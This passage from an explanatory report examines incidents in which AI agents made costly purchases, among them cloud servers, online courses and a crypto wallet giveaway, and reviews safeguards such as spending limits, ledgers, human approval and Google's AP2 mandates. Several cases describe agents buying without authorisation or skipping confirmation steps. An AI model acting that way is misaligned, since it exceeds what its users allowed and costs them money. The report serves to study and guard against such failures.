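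AWS later cut the bill by 71%, and the operator paid the remaining $1,894. "Bankrupted" is therefore an exaggeration, as far as anyone knows. On the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Kelly points out that the account rests on Lan Tian's write-up and on what the operator chose to report. The operator's version should be treated with care because they asked for donations when announcing the bill. Some members of the network were not neutral witnesses either, since they were apparently trying to waste the agent's money. Lan Tian's post has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic".

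Even so, the agent that duplicated servers made much the same mistake as the caterer's hypothetical agent, which reordered gloves every day because it had no record of the gloves already on order. But cloud servers start within minutes, so the agent that duplicated them could have checked what it already had running.

### Larger sums that are not purchases

The most repeated figure is $47,000. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes four agents that exchanged messages for 11 days until the monthly invoice arrived. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* describes two agents, whose bill the team discovered by checking a dashboard. Both versions go back to one engineer's post on Medium. In both, the money paid for the agents' own computing, so this was not a purchasing failure, but it shows how long bots can keep exchanging messages before anyone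 checks.

The same is true of a chief executive named Jenkins, who told Fortune (2026) that his agent had run up about $1,000 in a weekend. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that was billed $14,000 for one day, but attackers had stolen its access keys.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, an owner who writes as pashpashpash describes the largest loss, which occurred when an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency. The owner had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and permission to trade. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent tended to buy about $300 of the token at a time and send it to people who begged for money online. When a software error stopped its session from loading, the owner started a new one. The agent picked up its old habits from past transcripts, but did not learn from them that it already held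 a large number of tokens. It bought another $300 worth, checked the balance only afterwards, and sent all 52 million tokens to a stranger.

The post puts the loss at $450,000 in one place and $400,000 in another. Both figures are accurate only if the owner could have sold 5% of all the tokens without lowering their price, which is unlikely for a coin that strangers had created a few days earlier. Still, the post explains the cause better than any other report here, including which records survived the error, which were lost, and why the software's usual backup of the agent's memory never ran. A procurement agent could make the same mistake with stock or open orders after a crash.

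The story closest to a business purchase is the hardest to check. *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*, by Sujith, reports that an OpenClaw agent spent more than $8,000 on online courses with a saved card. The only source it gives is a "Reddit Developer Forum", and it gives different versions of the instruction. In one, the user asked the agent to find learning resources, and in another to find courses and enrol in the best ones. If the user asked only for resources, the purchase was unauthorised, like that of Fowler's eggs. If the user also asked the agent to enrol, the instruction lacked a budget, like the caterer's.

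| Case | Sum | Authority given | Likely cause | Who noticed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 eggs | Not published | Probably to fill a cart | Unknown | The owner | Presumably the owner |
| A dozen eggs | $31.43 | To search, with access to saved cards | Confirmation step failed | The user, from a card alert | The user, as far as reported |
| Swimsuit | Not published | To search | Confirmation step skipped | Not reported | The user, from a refund |
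| DN42 servers | $6,531.30, later $1,894 | Full access to a cloud account | Repeated set-up with no spending limit | The operator, from a card charge | The operator, after a reduction by AWS |
| Online courses | More than $8,000 | Accounts differ | Unclear instruction, saved card | The user, from a bank alert | Not reported |
| Lobstar Wilde's tokens | $400,000 to $450,000 on paper | Full control of a wallet | Lost record of its balance | People online | The agent's wallet |

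In at least three of the six cases, the first warning came from a bank or card company. The caterer would have had no such warning, because it pays for its gloves by invoice.

### Where are the business purchases?

Incident trackers include some purchases by companies' agents, but with little detail. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions unauthorised purchases through OpenClaw and refers to incidents in Taiwan. It cites excessive permissions as the cause but doesn't name a company or a sum. Nanda's *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue* warns procurement leaders with the story of a coding agent that deleted a database on the software platform Replit in July 2025. Nanda presumably had no real procurement failure to use instead.

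There are two obvious explanations. Either such failures are rare, or companies keep them quiet.

The failures could be rare because few agents have negotiated purchases. In Jain's survey, only about 14 procurement leaders had agents that did this for them. Many established systems, such as the bots that bargain with Walmart's small suppliers, choose only from terms that managers have approved. A good record for those bots is therefore weak evidence about language-model agents that write their own offers.

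Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet. Suppose the caterer settles with the glove seller for the $9,000 in damages estimated earlier. No judge would write a ruling, and the settlement would probably include a confidentiality clause, since the seller would not want it known that its bot sold a small company 15 years' worth of gloves. If the caterer keeps the gloves instead, its accounts will show $64,000 of expired stock, with nothing linking the waste to an AI agent. Many bad orders never lead to a settlement or expired stock, because someone cancels them the next morning and the supplier agrees. The RapidFlow Automation newsletter asserts, plausibly but without evidence, that most teams quietly absorb losses from bad orders.

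A rough calculation shows how much depends on secrecy. Suppose companies' agents closed 50,000 deals last year without human approval, and the press reported no serious failure. When something has not happened in n attempts, statisticians put the highest rate that is still reasonably likely at about 3 ÷ n. If every failure became public, the rate would therefore be at most:

3 ÷ 50,000 = 0.006%, or about three bad deals a year

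If only one failure in 100 became public, the same lack of public reports would be consistent with a failure rate 100 times higher, 0.6%, or about 300 bad deals out of 50,000 a year. The 50,000 is an invented figure, and nobody knows what share of failures companies disclose.

The lack of reports is better evidence that large losses are rare than that small ones are. A company that lost $10 million through its agent would have to explain it to auditors, insurers and perhaps a court. The press is also clearly interested, since the Washington Post covered an agent's purchase of a dozen eggs. There have therefore probably been few losses on that scale. A $20,000 loss can go unnoticed in a purchasing budget, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that losses of that size are rare.

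### Zillow and Nike

Two older failures of automated buying became public because the companies were listed on the stock market and lost enough money to affect their results. A company with billions in sales would not have to tell investors about a $120,000 glove contract.

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell, using software to estimate what each would be worth. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it said it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, about 8,200 of which were already under contract. The often-quoted figure of $881 million is the whole division's loss for 2021, including running costs.

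Zillow's losses are mainly an example of runaway spending. Each purchase could look reasonable at the estimated price, but the total spending made sense only if the estimates were right. The contracts also committed Zillow to losses on thousands of homes before it had paid for them. Physical context played a part too. In October, Zillow had stopped signing new contracts because it didn't have enough workers to renovate the homes it had.

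Automated offers can also lose money even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a company's program makes offers on 100 homes worth $300,000 each, offering $320,000 for half and $280,000 for the rest. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company buys 50 homes and overpays by $1 million. A procurement agent that sends offers to many suppliers has the same problem, because the suppliers accept the offers in which the agent's mistake favours them.

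Zillow's case differs from the caterer's in who made the decisions. Zillow's executives chose to expand quickly, and press reports from the time describe managers raising offers to win more homes. The software didn't negotiate its own terms. The mistakes also differed, since Zillow mainly misjudged future prices, while the caterer's agent agreed to a fine price for the gloves but got the quantity wrong.

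In June 2000, Nike started using demand-planning software from i2 Technologies. The system ordered far too many of some shoes, such as the Air Garnett, and too few Air Jordans. In February 2001, Nike announced that the problems would cost it about $100 million in sales that quarter, and its share price fell by about a fifth. Some retellings mistakenly give the loss as $400 million, which was roughly the budget for Nike's whole supply-chain project.

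According to press accounts, Nike placed some orders twice, once through the old system and once through the new one. These duplicate orders are the closest match to a procurement agent's errors, because neither system had a full record of what Nike had already ordered. The software also lacked accurate information about which shoes people wanted, though that isn't quite missing physical context. Nothing in the case resembles an unstated constraint in a negotiation, since the factories made what Nike ordered. Nike lost the most money on shoes it could have sold but hadn't made, which isn't a problem for a caterer that has too many gloves.

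Nike blamed the software, and i2 replied that Nike had not followed i2's recommended method for installing it. The public was left with two competing explanations, even though $100 million was at stake and investors were demanding answers. In a dispute over a deal between two agents, the buyer, the seller and the maker of each agent could easily give four different explanations.

### Surveys and success stories

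Reports of success need the same scrutiny as reports of failure, because surveys mostly measure what managers think. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives from March and April 2026. The executives said AI delivered less value in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other areas. This is a useful check on vendors' claims about savings, and Gartner had no obvious reason to understate AI's value. But the question covered AI in general, and executives can't report bad contracts they haven't discovered.

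Expectations are even weaker evidence. Global Supply Chain Council's *Procurement Is Buying AI and Forgetting to Redesign the Jobs* (2026) draws on two Gartner surveys, in which 63% of senior procurement leaders expected AI to improve performance significantly within three years, but only 25% had redesigned jobs because of it. Without that redesign, a company may have an agent placing orders and nobody responsible for questioning them, so failures may go unnoticed and unreported.

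Vendors usually measure savings when the customer signs. Pactum reports that its $28 million deal saved the customer about 2.7%. To judge that figure, a reader would need to know what price the saving was measured against, which terms the software could change, and whether the customer used what it bought. The glove contract would count as a $30,000 saving on the day the agent accepted it. The caterer would throw away the last of the expired gloves seven years later, when the vendor would no longer be updating its account of the deal.

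### What a useful report would record

The cases above suggest what an incident report about a purchase should contain:

- The exact instruction, since the story about the $8,000 courses changes completely with the wording.
- Everything the agent had access to, including saved cards, and any point at which a person approved the order.
- The full commitment, the amount paid so far, and the final loss after refunds and cancellations. For the DN42 servers, the first and last figures differ by more than $4,600.
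- Amounts from the bank or the supplier, because Operator got its own total wrong.
- What the agent's records showed when it placed the order. This is the strongest part of the Lobstar Wilde report.
- How long the problem went on, who noticed it and how.
- The number of orders the agent placed over the same period, so that readers can calculate a failure rate.

The company should also save the agent's instructions and data so that someone can rerun the purchase. If the agent repeats the mistake in eight of ten attempts, engineers can look for the fault, but if the mistake happens only once in 1,000, an engineer might test the agent all day and never see it.

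Some purchases already leave part of this record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for payments by AI agents, creates records that can show what information each participant received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). These records help settle disputes about what happened, but they don't get the buyer's money back.

Reconstructing a negotiation between two companies requires records from both. The caterer can publish its agent's messages, but only the seller has its sales records and its bot's instructions. This material could decide a lawsuit, so the seller has little reason to volunteer it.

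## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what does each one miss?

Companies publish too few of their failures for a buyer to learn from them, so the buyer has to limit the damage from its own. A safeguard has to act before the agent makes a commitment, because the caterer still owes the money even if its bank refuses the payment a month later.

### Limits outside the model

The simplest safeguard is a spending limit in the ordering software, where the seller's messages can't influence it. Ordinary code multiplies an order's price, quantity and duration and rejects any total above the limit. To stop the glove deal, the limit has to apply to the whole contract rather than the price per case.

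The MACH Alliance, a software industry group, built a prototype with such a limit, described in *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026). A retailer's agent needs 100 tents and may pay up to $94 each, and supplier agents run by other companies compete for the order. The buyer's software accepts offers within its limits and holds any others for a person. In an early version, the agent paid $91.88 on average, and in 3 of 20 runs it paid the full $94. The cheapest supplier would have accepted $86, so the retailer paid $800 more than necessary in each of those three runs, even though the deals passed every check. The maximum price capped the agent's spending but didn't give it a competing offer to bargain with.

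A limit in software can also stay secret. Some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment revealed their budgets to the seller. In the MACH Alliance's prototype, an automatic test blocks any new version of the software that puts a private figure into a prompt or an outgoing message. The test compares values instead of text because the model once wrote a figure as "9.168k".

An order limit stops runaway spending in one deal, but an agent can still place many orders that are each within the limit. The limit also doesn't prevent an agent from violating an unstated constraint or ordering goods for a storeroom that is already full.

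### A ledger of what the company could owe

A ledger extends the limit to all of an agent's deals. Before each offer or acceptance, the software checks that:

existing commitments + offers that suppliers can still accept + the new deal ≤ total limit

The software has to check the budget and reserve the amount of each new offer in the same step, so that two negotiations can't both claim the same money. When an offer lapses, the software releases the money.

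The amount to record depends on the contract's cancellation terms. If the caterer could cancel the glove deal with a month's notice, it would have about $3,333 at risk at any time. If it couldn't cancel, it would have $120,000 at risk. The onion contract had no maximum cost, so the software would have no amount to record and should send such a deal to a person.

A ledger makes it harder to bargain with several suppliers at once. With a $10,000 limit, the caterer's agent can have only one $10,000 offer open at a time. The MACH Alliance's buyer avoids this problem by asking every supplier for a final price and accepting none until all have answered. In its standard run, it could choose a supplier at $91.68 over one at $92.24. Without this rule, the first supplier to reply would get the order, as often happened in Magentic Marketplace. A real buyer would also need a deadline, or one supplier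 that didn't reply could hold up the order.

A ledger misses any commitment that nobody records. An agent with email access can write "agreed, 1,000 cases a year" without using the ordering software. The company can reduce this risk by telling suppliers beforehand that only a numbered purchase order binds it.

### The "Agent Contracts" proposal

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a formal way to write down an agent's limits. Their contract is between an agent and whoever assigns it a task, not between a buyer and a seller. It has seven parts:

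C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

| Part | What it sets | Possible entry for the gloves |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives | A request for 200 cases |
| O, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A purchase order with no blank fields |
| S, skills | The tools the agent may use | Search, quotations, ordering |
| R, resources | How much the agent may use up | 100,000 tokens and $10,000 in commitments |
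| T, time | When the task starts and how long it may last | Five working days |
| Φ, success criteria | What counts as success | 200 cases due before stock runs out |
| Ψ, termination conditions | What ends the task regardless of success | A limit reached, or a manager cancels |

The $10,000 entry adapts the scheme to purchasing. Ye and Tan's own examples of resources include tokens, searches, computing time and a few dollars of outside costs.

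If an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than its own. A glove buyer with $10,000 could give three sub-agents $3,000 each but not $10,000 each. Ye and Tan tested this rule using token budgets in 50 research tasks, each shared among three agents, and found no violations.

In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second reviewed it. With contracts, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem instead of 34,606, a 90% reduction, and solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. The drop in problems solved could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The agents under contract also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the saving didn't come from the token budget alone.

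An agent can exceed its token limit because the software learns how many tokens a model call used only after the call ends. In one research task, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. Purchases are easier to control because the company can see the price on the order before it commits. Ye and Tan's proposal is a good format for the caterer's mandate, but their experiments tested computing budgets, not purchases. They leave rules on when a person must give approval to future work.

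### Lists of permitted suppliers and terms

A company can also restrict which suppliers its agent buys from. The MACH Alliance's buying agent checks each supplier's digital credentials, including proof that the supplier's agent is authorized to make commitments on its behalf. The supplier with the best prices in the directory fails this check, so the buying agent never contacts it. A list of approved suppliers keeps out impostors. It can also keep out a firm that the company is in a legal dispute with, if someone remembers to remove that firm from the list. It doesn't protect against a bad offer from an honest supplier, and it may exclude a cheaper supplier.

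A list of permitted terms guards better against unstated constraints. Suppose the caterer bans automatic renewal and exclusivity. A three-year minimum purchase breaks neither ban, so the agent may accept it. If the caterer instead permits only single deliveries with payment in 30 days, the software sends the three-year offer to a person, even though nobody had anticipated a minimum purchase. The caterer has to describe only the deals it is happy with. However, the agent loses flexibility and becomes more like the older bots that choose from a menu.

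Software can compare terms only if both sides mean the same thing by them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, gives the example of a coffee order with a quantity of 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. The paper therefore recommends that companies agree on what each field means as well as its format. Agreed definitions don't cover a clause in an attached document if the agent never copies it into a field.

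### Project Vend's second phase

The second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, tested procedures, better tools and a supervising agent. Anthropic's report on it is the fullest public account of safeguards in a working business, but the company changed many things at once. It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. Claudius, the agent running the shop, could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records of customers and orders, and set itself reminders. It could also collect payment before ordering, which reduced the risk of buying an item that the customer then didn't pay for.

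The shop spread from San Francisco to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius, the shop's AI agent, had been answering requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, so its new prompt told it to check both with its research tools first. Its prices and delivery times went up, but both became more realistic. Nobody can separate the effect of the procedures from the effects of newer models and tools, or of employees growing tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

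#### The agent in charge

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it refused more than 100.

The fall in discounts also overstates the improvement, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount loses part of a sale's revenue, while a refund or credit loses all of it. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive.

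Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Neither objected to the onion contract, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts. Using a different company's model as the supervisor may help less than expected. The Australian report cites a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Clothius, an agent that made custom merchandise, was a better addition. Anthropic attributes this partly to its clearly separate job.

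#### The person who paid

Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so that it would always check with a person before making a purchase. The shop's better results therefore don't show how Claudius would have done with its own bank card. The safeguard also covered only purchases, so it couldn't stop the onion contract, which required no upfront payment.

### Required checks of stock and delivery dates

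A company can build similar procedures into its order form. The software could refuse any order until the form shows the stock on hand and on order, the free storage space, the latest useful delivery date and the person who will receive the goods.

Blank fields in a request form prompt an agent to ask for details that it might otherwise guess. The Australian report illustrates this with a chatbot that passes a travel request to a booking agent. If the request is ordinary text, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request is a form with the airport and class left blank, the booking agent stops and asks.

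An agent may also guess at an answer just to complete the form. The form should therefore take figures directly from the stock system where possible and show which answers came from the agent.

This check would have stopped the glove deal, because the first delivery wouldn't fit in the storeroom. A simpler rule that rejects any order for more than a year's supply would also have stopped it, and would catch many unit errors, such as ordering cases instead of boxes. Neither would have kept 120 eggs out of a café with no stove, because the eggs took up little space and a café could normally use them quickly. A form covers only the physical facts that somebody thought to include, and it doesn't catch a bad price or a liability clause.

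### Approval by a person

A human reviewer is the only safeguard here that could in principle catch all three failures. The kitchen manager might know that the storeroom is full, that the company never signs long contracts, and that $120,000 is absurd. But reviewers have to see the order, have time to read it, and know enough to object.

Most companies send orders above a certain amount to a person. The MACH Alliance's prototype pays nothing above $9,100 without approval. Its standard run settles at $9,168, so it always stops for approval. When language models did the negotiating, between 53% and 64% of runs stopped, and the rest paid without a person. Every run ordered 100 tents, and whether anyone reviewed the order depended on a few dollars. The Australian report suggests also sending a person any action that is unfamiliar or hard to reverse, or that the agent is unsure about. For the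 caterer, that would include every contract with more than one delivery, even if the first payment is small.

#### Delay

Waiting for a reviewer does almost no harm when the caterer buys gloves, since it uses less than one case a day and can reorder weeks ahead. But when a café orders bread, a reviewer who answers after the wholesaler's deadline leaves the café without sandwiches. Purchases that can't wait for review need narrow limits set in advance, such as a maximum number of loaves from one bakery.

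#### Approval by habit

People also approve things without reading them. The Australian report attributes this to automation bias, where reviewers trust a system's output and stop forming their own view, and decision fatigue, where they pay less attention as requests pile up and eventually approve by reflex. Matt Smith apparently approved a cart with 72 eggs in it even though it was the only cart he had to check.

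More review can therefore mean worse review. Suppose a company places 100 orders a day, including one mistake worth $20,000 and one worth $200. A reviewer who looks at all 100 catches half the mistakes, and one who looks at only the ten largest catches 90% of those among them. The figures are invented, but they show what is at stake:

| Orders reviewed | Expected loss from the large mistake | Expected loss from the small mistake | Total |
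|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | $10,000 | $100 | $10,100 |
| Ten largest | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

A company can test its reviewers by planting orders it knows are wrong. If they approve eight of 20, they miss 40% of that kind of mistake. The Australian report recommends such tests and a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that maximum, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

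A reviewer's decision also depends on how the order is presented. A reviewer is more likely to approve "Gloves at $40, 20% below limit" than "$120,000 over three years, 15 years' supply", though both describe the same order.

### Deals that wait for confirmation

An agent can also negotiate a deal that takes effect only if a named person confirms it, say within 48 hours. Both companies' agents can work at full speed, and the caterer owes nothing until that person confirms. The condition has to be part of the agreement with the seller, because the caterer's internal rules probably wouldn't undo its agent's acceptance.

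The Australian report proposes a related measure, a clearance period during which either company can intervene before a deal becomes final. If nobody intervenes, the deal goes through, so the caterer would be left with 3,000 cases of gloves if the kitchen manager were on holiday. A deal that needs confirmation would lapse instead. The confirmation has to come from a system that the agent can't use, or the agent may confirm its own deal.

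Sellers may object, because they have to hold the price and perhaps the stock. The cost is small for ordinary goods. If one deal in 20 falls through and each failure costs the seller $100, the condition costs an average of $5 a deal. A seller of scarce goods would lose more and might refuse.

The Australian report also suggests that both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before they commit. That would expose the confusion over bags and crates. It wouldn't expose the mistake in the glove deal, where both agents had the terms right, but it would give the manager something short to read. The software should also check the agent's authority again at this point, in case someone has lowered the limit during the negotiation, as in the report's server purchase example.

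The Australian report groups safeguards by who can impose them. A company can decide on its own to require approval of its agent's orders, but clearance periods need a marketplace or an agreement between the companies, and the open internet may offer neither. The Gradient Institute based its framework on published research and talks with companies. The framework lists options for each risk but doesn't measure how well they work.

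### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives companies a common way to prove what a user authorised an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records. The seller receives the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The companies that handle the payment receive the Payment Mandate, which covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. The seller's agent therefore doesn't need to see the buyer's maximum price.

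If the user is present, they see the final order and approve both mandates. If the agent will buy later on its own, each mandate has two versions. An open mandate sets conditions in advance, and a closed one covers a specific purchase. For the gloves, the steps would be:

1. The kitchen manager asks for 200 cases. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. A screen with no language model behind it shows both drafts to the manager, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The software signs them.
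3. The agent finds a seller and fills a cart. The seller signs a record of the exact order.
4. The agent creates and signs the two closed mandates. A digital fingerprint of the seller's record ties them to that order.
5. The company that holds the caterer's payment details checks the Payment Mandate against the manager's conditions and issues a payment token.
6. The seller checks the order against the Checkout Mandate and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.
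7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

A seller that isn't sure it can meet the request can also bring the user back in to confirm the order, much as a salesperson might have done by phone.

#### What the mandates can limit

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines conditions for the permitted sellers, items and quantities, the amount of each payment, the total budget, and when and how often the agent may pay. The quantity has to match exactly, so a mandate for 200 cases would rule out an order for 1,000. But the seller checks the quantity, and it has a reason to prefer the larger order. If the seller ignored the mandate, the signed records would at least help the caterer prove it.

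AP2 has no standard condition for a delivery date, storage space, renewal or minimum purchase. A cart with 200 cases could pass AP2's checks even if the seller's terms required 1,000 a year. Developers can define new conditions, but the seller's software would have to support them.

The budget condition also misses commitments, because it counts only payments. Suppose the manager had set a $10,000 budget and monthly payments but no quantity, and the glove seller billed $3,333 a month. AP2 would allow the first three payments and block the fourth, but the caterer would still owe about $110,000.

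#### Authorised but not wanted

A signature proves that the manager approved the text on the screen, but not that the manager read it carefully or that the agent understood the request when drafting it. If the draft said 1,000 cases and the manager approved it out of habit, every later check would succeed. The records might even weaken the caterer's position, because the seller could show that a person had authorised the order. The specification describes the mandates as evidence of what each party saw and leaves others to resolve disputes.

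Aashis Luitel, writing in Fortune, describes a more basic gap in record-keeping. In Luitel's example, someone tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Luitel wants a record that links the account, the agent and the task, with a check before each action. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would require certain agents to keep records of their actions, but it wouldn't expressly require evidence that links different companies' systems.

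#### Who controls the standard

Google launched AP2 in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which announced the handover on 28 April (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing the payment standard. The group is also working on Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard framework. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says the framework turns a user's authorisation into evidence that other companies can check. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that x402, a standard for payments in digital currency, is separate from AP2 and has its own 40-member foundation.

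The first version of AP2 mainly supports card payments. The caterer pays for its gloves by invoice, so its order might never pass through AP2.

### The glove deal, one safeguard at a time

The table assumes that each safeguard is the only one in place, that the seller is on the caterer's approved list and that the stock records are correct.

| Safeguard | Effect on the glove deal | What could still get through |
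|---|---|---|
| $50 limit per case | None, since the price is $40 | Any quantity |
| $10,000 limit per contract | The software rejects the deal | Twelve separate orders of $10,000 |
| Ledger with a $10,000 total limit | The software rejects the deal | A promise by email that nobody records |
| Agent Contract | The software rejects the deal if the resources include purchase commitments | Bad terms within the budget |
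| List of approved suppliers | None | Any bad offer from an approved supplier |
| List of permitted terms | The three-year minimum goes to a person | 200 cases of gloves that aren't safe for food |
| Supervising agent | Uncertain, because the $30,000 "saving" may look attractive | Mistakes that both models make |
| Approval above $10,000 | The finance director sees it and probably refuses | A large order approved by habit, or a small one with bad terms |
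| Confirmation within 48 hours | The caterer owes nothing until someone confirms | A deal with a seller that rejects the condition |
| Check of stock and delivery | The software rejects the deal for lack of space | 200 cases at a bad price |
| AP2 mandate for 200 cases | The seller's software should refuse an order for 1,000 | 200 cases with a yearly minimum in the seller's terms |
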